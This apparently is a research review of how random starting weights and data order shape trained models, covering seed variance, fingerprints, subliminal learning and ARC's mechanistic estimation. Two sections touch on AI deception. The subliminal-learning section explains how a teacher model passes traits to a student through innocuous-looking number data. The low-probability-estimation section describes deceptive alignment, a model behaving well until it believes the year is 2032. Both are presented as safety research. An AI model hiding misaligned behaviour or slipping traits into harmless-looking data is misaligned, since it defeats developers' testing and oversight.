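The loss kept falling while the divergence rose, so the models were improving in different ways. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they began, which is still quite close, because untrained models all make nearly uniform predictions. The trained models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. A forecast that works for typical text may therefore fail on the words that carry most of the content.

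### Runs that split into two groups

An average over runs can hide that some succeed completely while others fail. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

Such a split can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose failed runs score zero and successful ones score 80 percent. If the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises only from 32 to 48 percent, but the most common result jumps from 0 to 80. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden breakthrough. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, although successes first appeared abruptly, once networks had three layers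 or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the units that work in parallel within an attention layer.)

Architecture can also rule out success. In a similar experiment on counting, one-layer networks did almost perfectly on sequences of the lengths they had trained on, but every one failed on longer sequences, whatever its width or seed. With four layers, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose as the networks got wider, so a larger network isn't always more likely to succeed.

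All-or-nothing scoring could artificially split the runs into two groups, since one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. To check this, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly, and found that the runs still formed two groups.

They didn't have the compute to train large language models from scratch hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, and gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this with 80 different reinitializations for each mixture.

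When 5 percent of the training data came from MMLU, most models scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around 25 percent or higher. A model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers, so the split mainly reflects whether models have relearned the answer format rather than how much they know.

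The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't split in this way with 10 percent MMLU data, and all 80 versions scored around 25 percent or higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The larger model did split into groups when the share of MMLU data was lower, so a bigger model may need fewer examples before every run succeeds.

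### When larger models still disagree

In a third experiment, which gave a different result, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary and get "Can the dog that can't swim run?" Moving the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences made the models more likely to learn one rule or the other.

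In the mixture that mostly favored the English rule, three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the two rules, and few applied either rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100 percent, but with some seeds they learned the wrong rule and scored 0. More capacity reduces disagreement between seeds when small models fail for lack of capacity, but it may not help when the training data allows two workable solutions.

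Results are also mixed on whether benchmark scores vary less between seeds in larger models. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 points for language models with 1.34 billion weights and 0.03 to 0.09 points for models with 3.33 billion, but three runs are too few to measure a spread reliably. In Dufour and colleagues' much larger set of image generators, the standard deviation of the quality score was between about 1 and 2 percent of the average at every model size, and the largest models did not vary least.

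### Learning to repeat a sequence

The PolyPythias checkpoints also show when a skill appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence. Given the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, the model should predict another 9. The paper looked for the earliest checkpoint at which 9 was the model's most likely next token.

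Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs at 160 million weights did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. In the run examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads. Before it, two important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one attended to the preceding token and the other to the token it needed to copy. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. On the tasks they tested this way, the earlier model recovered most of the missing ability without further training, so the main obstacle was learning where to attend.

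One proposed explanation for why success becomes more reliable with size is that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern. If each head had a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 34 percent of the time with 8 heads and 96 percent with 64. This calculation is simplified, because real heads aren't independent and repetition requires at least two that work together. In experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads consistently improved learning. The number of heads is part of the architecture, so it can help predict the odds of success even when the starting weights are unknown.

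The perfect success rates at the two larger sizes come from a single test sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues used several copying sequences, only seven of the ten 410-million-weight runs solved all of them, and they analyzed only those seven. They chose single sequences because a model can learn different examples of the same task at different times. Whether a run counts as having learned a skill therefore depends partly on the test.

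### What the seeds actually changed

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to initialization, but the standard PolyPythias seeds also change how the training data is arranged. The training program shuffles documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences of equal length, so a new seed produces new sequences as well as a new order. Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison has the same confound, and Zhao and colleagues' seeds for addition and counting changed both the starting weights and the data order.

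Van der Wal and colleagues also released additional runs with 160 million weights to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Three "data-seed" runs use the original starting weights with new data orders, and three "weight-seed" runs were meant to use new starting weights with the original data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the weights in the weight-seed runs differ from the original model's at step 0, as intended, but match them exactly at step 1, apparently because something had reset them.

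The weight-seed runs therefore don't test different initializations. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to compare how starting weights and data order affect what different kinds of text contribute to learning, and concluded that data order might matter somewhat more. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the runs meant to vary the starting weights all used the same ones. The data-seed runs are still useful for studying data order, and the standard runs do have different starting weights.

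### Experiments that separate the starting weights

Earlier studies that varied one factor at a time disagreed about whether starting weights or data order matters more. Jordan reviews several of them. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan found in 2019 that starting weights affected individual predictions more than data order did when the learning rate was lower than ideal. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the starting weights made predictions more consistent but fixing the data order did not. Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order had the larger effect.

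These results needn't conflict, because the relative effects of initial weights and data order can change with the task and the training recipe. In Dodge and colleagues' BERT experiments, the best and worst draws of the final layer's weights differed more than the best and worst data orders on three small datasets, but less on a larger one. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset has more examples to reorder and provides more updates to move the weights away from their starting values. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* combined five model seeds with three data orders and found that the two factors had similar effects on accuracy for unfamiliar inputs.

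*Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the seed changed only the starting weights and not the data order. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was fairly stable, so models with similar perplexity could still have different benchmark scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaging the outputs of models that differed only in their starting weights brought most of the benefit of averaging fully independent models. Varying only the data order worked slightly better. Either source of randomness alone can therefore produce models whose errors differ enough for averaging to help.

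Dufour and colleagues distinguished the sources of chance in the most detail, using image generators. They separately varied the starting weights, the data order, and the random noise that the training method mixes into the images at every step, with about 25 runs in each condition. Their score measures how far the statistics of 50,000 generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

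| What varied | Standard deviation of score | Share of the full standard deviation | Share of the full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |

The variances for the three separate sources sum to 129 percent of the variance when everything varies. They would sum to 100 percent if the sources acted independently and their effects added up, so the excess may mean that the effect of one source depends on the others. It could also be chance, because a variance estimated from 25 runs is typically off by nearly 30 percent.

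The grid of ten initial draws and fifteen settings of the other random choices gives better evidence. The draw that was worst on average came last in eight of the fifteen settings. Most draws ranked in the top three under some settings and in the bottom three under others. The rankings under two different settings had an average correlation of 0.36. So some of a draw's quality carries over between settings, but most of the differences between draws don't reliably do so. The 45 percent in the table includes this interaction between draw and setting, so a forecast based on the starting weights alone could account for less than 45 percent of the variance.

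### Attempts to forecast how a run will end

None of these experiments produced a rule for predicting a run's outcome from its starting weights. The closest attempts use weights or scores from later in training, and even those predictions are limited.

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict a language model's final score from simple statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. They used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, then fitted a formula that predicts the final score from the number of checkpoints in each state. The formula explained 99 percent of the variance in final scores for the largest models and between 3 and 75 percent for the other sizes. These figures measure how well the formula fits the ten runs used to construct it. With four independent counts for ten runs, a formula fitted to pure noise would explain 44 percent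 on average. The 99 percent clearly exceeds that, but it mostly reflects the two outlier runs.

They hoped to use the method to stop bad runs early, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make reliable predictions. An earlier warning may be possible, because the weights of the two outlier runs had departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped.

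Early scores don't predict the final ranking of seeds well for image generators either. Dufour and colleagues ranked the seeds after 200,000 of 2 million training steps and again at the end. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.61, depending on model size. The ranking at 1.1 million steps still had a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.81 with the final one.

Some outcomes become predictable after pretraining. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained geography models with fourteen different seeds each. The good models always scored at least 0.31 on the mixed angles, and the bad ones never scored above 0.10. The choice of pretrained model explained 89.9 percent of the variance, compared with 74 percent among randomly chosen runs, probably because the seven included very good and very bad models. One could therefore forecast a model's success from a single fine-tuning run, but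 only after pretraining it.

Zhao and colleagues' addition task would suit a proper test of whether initialization predicts a run's outcome, because training takes little compute and both outcomes are common at some sizes. Researchers could train from many initializations, using several data orders for each, and fit a prediction rule on some of the initializations. They could then check whether the rule does better than always guessing the more common outcome on unseen initializations and data orders. Until someone does this, the best available forecast for a run is the success rate of other runs with the same architecture and training recipe.

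## Traces of the starting weights in trained language models

Nobody can yet use a language model's starting weights to predict what it will be like after training, but those weights may still leave traces in the trained model. Researchers have looked for these traces in models' internal activity, in the text they write, and in how easily one model picks up another's preferences.

### Untrained transformers favor certain tokens

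An untrained language model can favor some next tokens over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed randomly initialized transformers thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked highest. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token ranked first for up to 10.2 percent of the sequences. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give each token 0.002 percent.

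| Model | Seed | Top token's share, 64-token inputs | Top token's share, 1,024-token inputs | Same top token at every length tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, small | 42 | 2.6% | 5.2% | No |
| GPT-2 style, small | 43 | 3.0% | 6.75% | Yes |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion | 42 | 3.95% | 6.35% | Yes |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion | 43 | 5.2% | 10.2% | Yes |
| LLaMA style, small | 42 | 0.06% | 0.07% | No |
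| LLaMA style, small | 43 | 0.09% | 0.07% | No |

The favored token changed with the seed. Li and colleagues used the same embeddings and output layer for both seeds, so the change must come from the random weights between those layers.

The effect almost disappears in the LLaMA-style model, whose most common token came first only 6 to 9 times in 10,000. In 10,000 random picks from its 32,000 tokens, the most common token would usually appear four or five times.

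### Why unrelated inputs end up looking alike

The cause resembles that of initial guessing bias in image classifiers. Some activation functions produce outputs whose average isn't zero. In a transformer, this happens in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and pass each token separately through ordinary neurons.

In a wide ReLU layer whose input sums have mean 0 and variance 1, the outputs have mean 0.40 and mean square 0.5. For two unrelated inputs, the outputs are independent, so their product averages 0.40², or 0.16. Cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For these outputs it is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 (1/π before rounding). Li and colleagues proved that another such layer raises the similarity to 0.49 and that it approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, whose outputs average zero, the similarity stays at 0.

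Attention strengthens the effect, because small starting weights make it average almost evenly over the tokens so far. Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and cancels much of the rest. If a ReLU layer has already given all tokens a similarity of 1/π, the averages of two unrelated sequences of T tokens have a similarity of

T / (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens.

Skip connections weaken this effect in complete transformers. In a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, the average similarity between unrelated sequences was 0.46. It was 0.25 with only the MLP layers and about 0.0001 with only the attention layers, so attention amplifies the effect but doesn't start it.

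The output layer scores each token by how well its embedding matches the model's final hidden vector. If these vectors all point in roughly the same direction, the same few tokens keep scoring highest. In 76 of 100 random models, the model most often predicted the token that best matched the shared direction.

The LLaMA design probably avoids this token preference because its MLP layers multiply each activation by another random sum, which is negative as often as positive, so the products average close to zero. As with initial guessing bias, the initialization statistics determine how strong the preference is, while the favored token depends on the particular random weights drawn.

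Training on ordinary text has to remove a preference this strong, because giving high probability to an arbitrary token would keep the loss high. By about step 256, the models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied had learned how common each token is.

### Matching a trained model to its starting weights

Li and colleagues therefore looked for a subtler trace in the last hidden layer, which training shapes less directly than the predicted tokens. Their test, SeedPrint, checks whether two models have a common origin:

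1. Give both models the same random inputs and record the activity of their last hidden layers.
2. List the positions in that layer with the highest average activity in each model, and keep those on both lists.
3. At each of these positions, measure how closely the two models' activity rises and falls together from input to input.
4. Compare these correlations with those from two tables of independent random numbers that have gone through the same steps.

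The test classifies the models as related if correlations this high would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time (p < 0.01).

Li and colleagues tried the test on four small LLaMA-style models, which they trained from different random starting weights on the same 10 billion or so tokens in the same order. The test matched all four models to their own starting weights, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Four pairings of a trained model with another model's starting weights gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.49. Results were similar for Qwen-style models. The LLaMA-style design has almost no favored tokens at initialization, so the test must detect something other than a strong token preference.

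Even a weak similarity between two models can produce a very low p-value when there are many inputs. Li and colleagues report that the correlations between a trained model and its starting weights were small and overlapped with those for unrelated models. With 10,000 inputs, an ordinary correlation of 0.05 is easy to detect because it is five standard errors from zero. But it accounts for only 0.25 percent of the variance, so the starting model's activity would be almost useless for predicting the trained model's.

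Li and colleagues also tested SeedPrint on larger models, comparing Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, with five fine-tuned versions of it. All five matched, including Code Llama, which had trained on another 500 billion tokens (p = 0.002). SeedPrint can therefore recognize related models of this size. But the test doesn't show that such models still carry a trace of their random starting weights, because Llama-2-7B was already fully pretrained before fine-tuning, and what the models share could come from that pretraining.

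### Telling models apart by their text

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had several models continue the openings of a million web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model had produced each text. All the models in the table except the public ones were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

| What differed between the models | Classifier accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
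|---|---|---|
| Everything (six public models with 7 billion weights) | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Model size | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Initial draw and data order | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Weight decay | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| Initial draw only | 39.9% | 33.3% |

Suzuki and colleagues also trained models that differed only in data order. A simpler classifier, which only counts words and word pieces, told these models apart better than models that differed only in their starting weights, and about as well as models that differed in both. Data order therefore seems to have the larger effect on word choice, but the classifier was still right 38.0 percent of the time when only the starting weights varied. Suzuki and colleagues go a little too far when they suggest from these results that the starting weights don't affect word frequencies.

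At 39.9 percent accuracy, a single text is very weak evidence of which draw its model started from, but many texts together make identification easy. Suppose the classifier attributes 40 percent of a model's texts to that model and 30 percent to each of the other two. Over 1,000 texts, the correct model leads each of the others by about 100 texts, nearly four times the standard deviation of that lead.

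For the same reason, a trace can reliably identify a model even though no user would notice it. Users do notice whether a model has a skill or how it handles an unusual request, and these can vary between seeds, but neither study connects its fingerprints to such differences. The text classifier is also trained on the finished models' writing, so it can't be used to predict before training how a particular draw of starting weights will affect a model's wording.

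### Why the first token attracts attention

Li and colleagues also propose that initialization explains attention sinks, which are common in trained language models. In an attention sink, many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token in a text, regardless of what that token is.

At initialization, attention at position i averages the values of i tokens. If these values are unrelated and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/i, so the standard deviation at position 100 is a tenth of that at position 1. The first token is therefore an outlier before training begins, and the proposal is that training builds on this difference.

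To test this, Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models with the attention output at position i multiplied by √(i/T), where T is the maximum text length, which makes the starting variance the same at every position. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than a quarter of its attention on average. The altered model had almost no sinks, while the ordinary one had many. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text were about the same (21.0 and 21.3, respectively). Multiplying by √i instead reduced the number of sinks but did not remove them all.

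This supports a link between the uneven variance and the sinks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of initialization, because the multiplier stayed in place throughout training. If the explanation is right, attention sinks can be predicted from the initialization statistics alone, since the first token is the outlier in every random draw of the starting weights.

### Learning a preference from unrelated data

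In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which shared starting weights seemed to have a large effect on behavior. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. This matters for AI safety because a misaligned teacher could pass on its behavior through data that looks harmless.

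The effect did not appear between independently initialized models, and Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point would help. The argument covers a single training step. Let θ0 be the weights that the teacher and student share, and let the teacher take one small gradient step d that lowers its own loss. For any unrelated input, let J be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's step changes its outputs on that input by about Jd. If the student, still at θ0, takes one gradient step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's new outputs, its weights change by

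s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

d · s = η |Jd|²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. Because d points downhill on the teacher's loss, a small step that overlaps with d also lowers that loss. At worst, if Jd is zero, it leaves the loss unchanged. This holds whatever input the student sees.

For example, suppose the teacher and student each have two weights, p and q, which produce an output p + q for the teacher's task and an unrelated output p − 2q. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1, so its task output rises by 0.2 and its unrelated output falls by 0.1. The student has to lower its own unrelated output by 0.1, and the most direct way is to lower p by 0.02 and raise q by 0.04. This also raises its task output by 0.02, although its training did not include that task.

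A network with different starting weights generally has a different J. If the student's unrelated output were p + q, lowering it by 0.1 would also lower the task output by 0.1, moving the student away from the teacher's trait.

### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier, where the teacher and student share random starting weights rather than a pretrained model. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student sees only images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

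*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with 100 seeds. The students classified 55.3 percent of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 percent. Guessing would get 10 percent.

Training doesn't change the student's weights leading into its ten digit outputs, so the student classifies digits using the random starting values of those weights. This can work because the teacher's inner layers adapted to nearly the same output weights during training, and the student's inner layers have moved toward the teacher's. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues could reset many layers to their starting weights with little loss of accuracy.

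The one-step argument doesn't guarantee that the overlap lasts over many steps, so Kitkana and Arora measured it during training. Judging by the directions of the gradients, 78 percent of the steps that improved the match with the teacher also lowered the loss on digits. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for these two objectives was only 0.0075. When they removed this overlap from every step, the students matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1 percent, so a very weak alignment can have a large effect if it persists.

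Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work out the theory for this classifier in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and call shared initialization a strict prerequisite for the effect. In this experiment, the student needs the same initial draw as the teacher to learn from its outputs, but knowing those starting weights isn't enough to predict what the teacher will learn.

### Models that share only part of their history

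In the language-model experiments, "shared initialization" meant that teacher and student began fine-tuning from the same pretrained model. They therefore shared the pretraining data, the data order and the final pretrained weights, as well as the starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* separates these factors using variants of two language models, Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with about a billion. Because the released PolyPythia weight-seed models did not actually vary the starting weights, the study includes two newly trained models that do.

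Each teacher was a model fine-tuned to favor an animal, such as dogs, and each student was trained on 10,000 of a teacher's number sequences. The experiments measured the probability that the student assigned to the animal's name after prompts such as "My favorite animal is the". Control students were trained on number sequences from the same base model before fine-tuning.

A student counts as an exceedance if its probability for the animal is higher than that of every control for the same pair of models. This standard is strict because the highest control is often unusual. It can reveal transfer that happens in only a minority of runs, which an average might hide. The table also gives the median gain over the matching control among exceedances.

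| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial draw, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial draw | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial draw, not training corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
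| OLMo: training corpus, not initial draw | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

To estimate how many students would beat every control by luck, the study repeatedly shuffled the labels marking which students were controls. For Pythia models that shared neither initial draw nor data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95 percent of the shuffles. The counts in the other conditions were also clearly above chance, so subliminal learning does not require a shared initial draw.

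In Pythia models, sharing the teacher's starting weights still helps a student acquire the teacher's preference. In matched comparisons for the dog preference, students that shared the teacher's starting weights but not its data order gained 7.8 points more than those that shared only the data order, and 6.8 points more than those that shared neither. The teacher and the students that shared its starting weights had each trained for 143,000 steps on differently ordered data, so some effect of those weights lasted to the end of pretraining. This is stronger evidence than a fingerprint because the effect appears in behavior, though only when one model trains on another's output.

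The OLMo results don't show the same advantage. Models that shared only the corpus did at least as well as models that shared only the starting weights, and the differences among the three mismatched conditions were not statistically significant. Training on a different corpus may erase more of the effect of shared starting weights than reordering the same data does. But the OLMo experiments also used larger models and a different animal (elephants), so the cause is unclear.

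Transfer is strongest when teacher and student begin fine-tuning from identical pretrained weights. Repeating pretraining with the same initial weights and data order doesn't recreate this advantage, because small numerical differences during pretraining are enough to make the resulting weights differ. When the study retrained Pythia-160M with its original seed and data order on different hardware, transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

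The size of the gains also calls for some caution, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students barely got worse at it.

### What carries the preference

Strong transfer from teacher to student depends not only on shared starting weights but also on something that the models learn during pretraining. In the Pythia experiments, a teacher and student from the same partly trained model began fine-tuning from identical weights, whatever the stage of pretraining. Transfer was still weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later, although the early teachers had already learned the preference almost perfectly.

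Part of the signal is the frequency of each number. The study counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently from those counts. Students trained on them acquired 40 to 92 percent of the usual preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In many cases a student therefore needs to learn only which numbers the teacher produces most often. Earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so what carries the signal seems to vary between models.

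Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through the models' internal activity. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model toward some behavior when added to this activity. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher largely like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. On this account, transfer between different models fails because they represent the same concept in different directions. For instance, an OLMo model steered with its own vectors became worse at predicting number sequences that a Qwen model had written under the same traits.

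The Pythia experiments only partly support this account. How well a teacher's vector could steer the student correlated with how much preference was transferred, but the correlation disappeared after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Blank and colleagues also concluded that language models need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam for subliminal learning, but the Pythia students learned with plain SGD once the learning rate was high enough.

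The student may not end up with the teacher's exact preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much the probability of each of 30 related answers rose in each of their experiments. In about 75 percent of cases, an answer other than the teacher's rose the most. For example, a teacher that favored "emerald" could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

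Transfer between different models is easier when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the numbers it generates. In a version of the Pythia experiment, students generated ordinary text with animal words filtered out, and training moved their next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. All the students gained more of the teacher's animal preference than their controls did, and sharing the teacher's pretrained model gave no consistent advantage. The preference also passed between models of different sizes, which can't have the same starting weights. The teacher's probabilities still included those for animal names, so much of the signal was explicit. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student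 came from the same model.

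## Estimating behavior from weights, beginning with random networks

A network's weights determine its output on every input, so in principle we can work out how often it will behave in a particular way without running it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, is trying to make this practical. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, because every network starts out that way. The inductive step would update the estimate each time a training step changes the weights.

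An estimate of this kind describes the network with its current weights, rather than forecasting from initialization, and the inductive step would have to follow the whole course of training. It therefore avoids the problem that tiny changes in the starting weights can alter the outcome, but the network still has to be trained.

### Why sampling misses rare behavior

People usually measure how often a network fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If it fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million inputs has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. Rare failures still matter, because they can become much more common when the inputs change.

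*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but would act differently in other circumstances. Testers could show the model fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them.

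Harmful behavior might still be detectable from the weights. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different sign that the year is 2032, and the model behaves harmfully only when all three are active. If each is active on one input in a million, independently of the others, all three are active on one input in 10¹⁸. That rate is too low to measure by testing, but someone who had found the three neurons could calculate it. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

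ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested behavior resembles tested behavior. One ARC researcher illustrates the difference from sampling with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and 600 of them score +1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2 if we assume the unchecked numbers are similar to the checked ones. For a mechanistic estimate, we start with a reason to expect an average of zero and adjust only for the numbers already checked, which gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

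### Passing a distribution through the network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the base case, a network with random weights. The method estimates each output's average over all inputs for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of fully connected layers. The weights come from He initialization, and the inputs are lists of independent standard normal numbers.

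Theories of the infinite-width limit usually fix the input and average over random draws of the weights. Wu and colleagues instead fix one draw and average over inputs. Two draws with the same initialization statistics generally have different averages, so the estimate has to use the specific weights drawn.

Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the network's activity from layer to layer. The simplest case is one ReLU neuron whose input sum z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Negative sums contribute nothing, so the average output is

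E[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · exp(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π),

or about 0.40σ.

Now take two neurons, A and B, with standard normal inputs x₁ and x₂:

A = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

B = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

The variance of A's input sum is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so A averages 0.40. The variance of B's input sum is 1.69, so its standard deviation is 1.3 and B averages 0.52. If the next layer computes S = 2A − B, the average of S is 0.28. This is exact apart from rounding, whereas sampling would need about 16,000 inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

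Estimation becomes difficult when S passes through another ReLU, because the average of ReLU(S) depends on the whole distribution of S, which is not normal. If we treat S as normal, with about the right mean and variance, we get 0.66, but the true average is 0.56.

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Let g(μ) be the average ReLU output when the input is normal with mean μ and a given variance. The corrected average is then

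E[ReLU(S)] ≈ g + (κ₃/6) g‴ + (κ₄/24) g⁗,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of S, and the primes stand for derivatives with respect to μ. In the example, κ₃ is about 1.6 and κ₄ about 4.5, and the corrections bring the estimate down from 0.66 to 0.61.

The remaining error is large because S has only two terms. In a wide network, each input sum has hundreds of terms that are only weakly related, so it is much closer to normal and a few corrections go a long way. The whole procedure is:

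1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Use the layer's weights to turn these into the cumulants of the next layer's input sums. This step needs no approximation.
3. Use corrections like the ones above to get the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, up to a chosen order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and read off the mean at the end.

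For K = 2, the method also tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons, and for K = 3 it adds the analogous quantity for every three neurons. In the example, the input sums of A and B have a covariance of 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. Each neuron is active half the time, so the leading-order approximation multiplies this by ½ × ½, which gives an output covariance of 0.08, compared with the true value of 0.086.

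The same shortcut works badly for the variance of a single neuron, giving A a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. Covariances between different neurons shrink as a network gets wider, and so does the error in approximating them, but the error in a neuron's own variance would stay the same. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately. When they removed this refinement and a related one, their estimates stopped improving with width.

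### How the estimates compare with sampling

A sampling estimate with a typical error of ε needs about 1/ε² inputs. Running one input through a layer of width n takes about n² operations, so at fixed depth the total number of operations grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that for their best algorithm it grows only as n/ε², assuming that the activation function is a polynomial and that ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In their experiments, the method also worked with ReLU, tanh and GELU activations.

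With a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, its advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, adding fourth-order cumulants made it less efficient than sampling, whose accuracy doesn't fall with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this.

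These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When Wu and colleagues measured running time instead, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did less well than it had by operation count. They attribute the difference to a small part of the code that they had not optimized.

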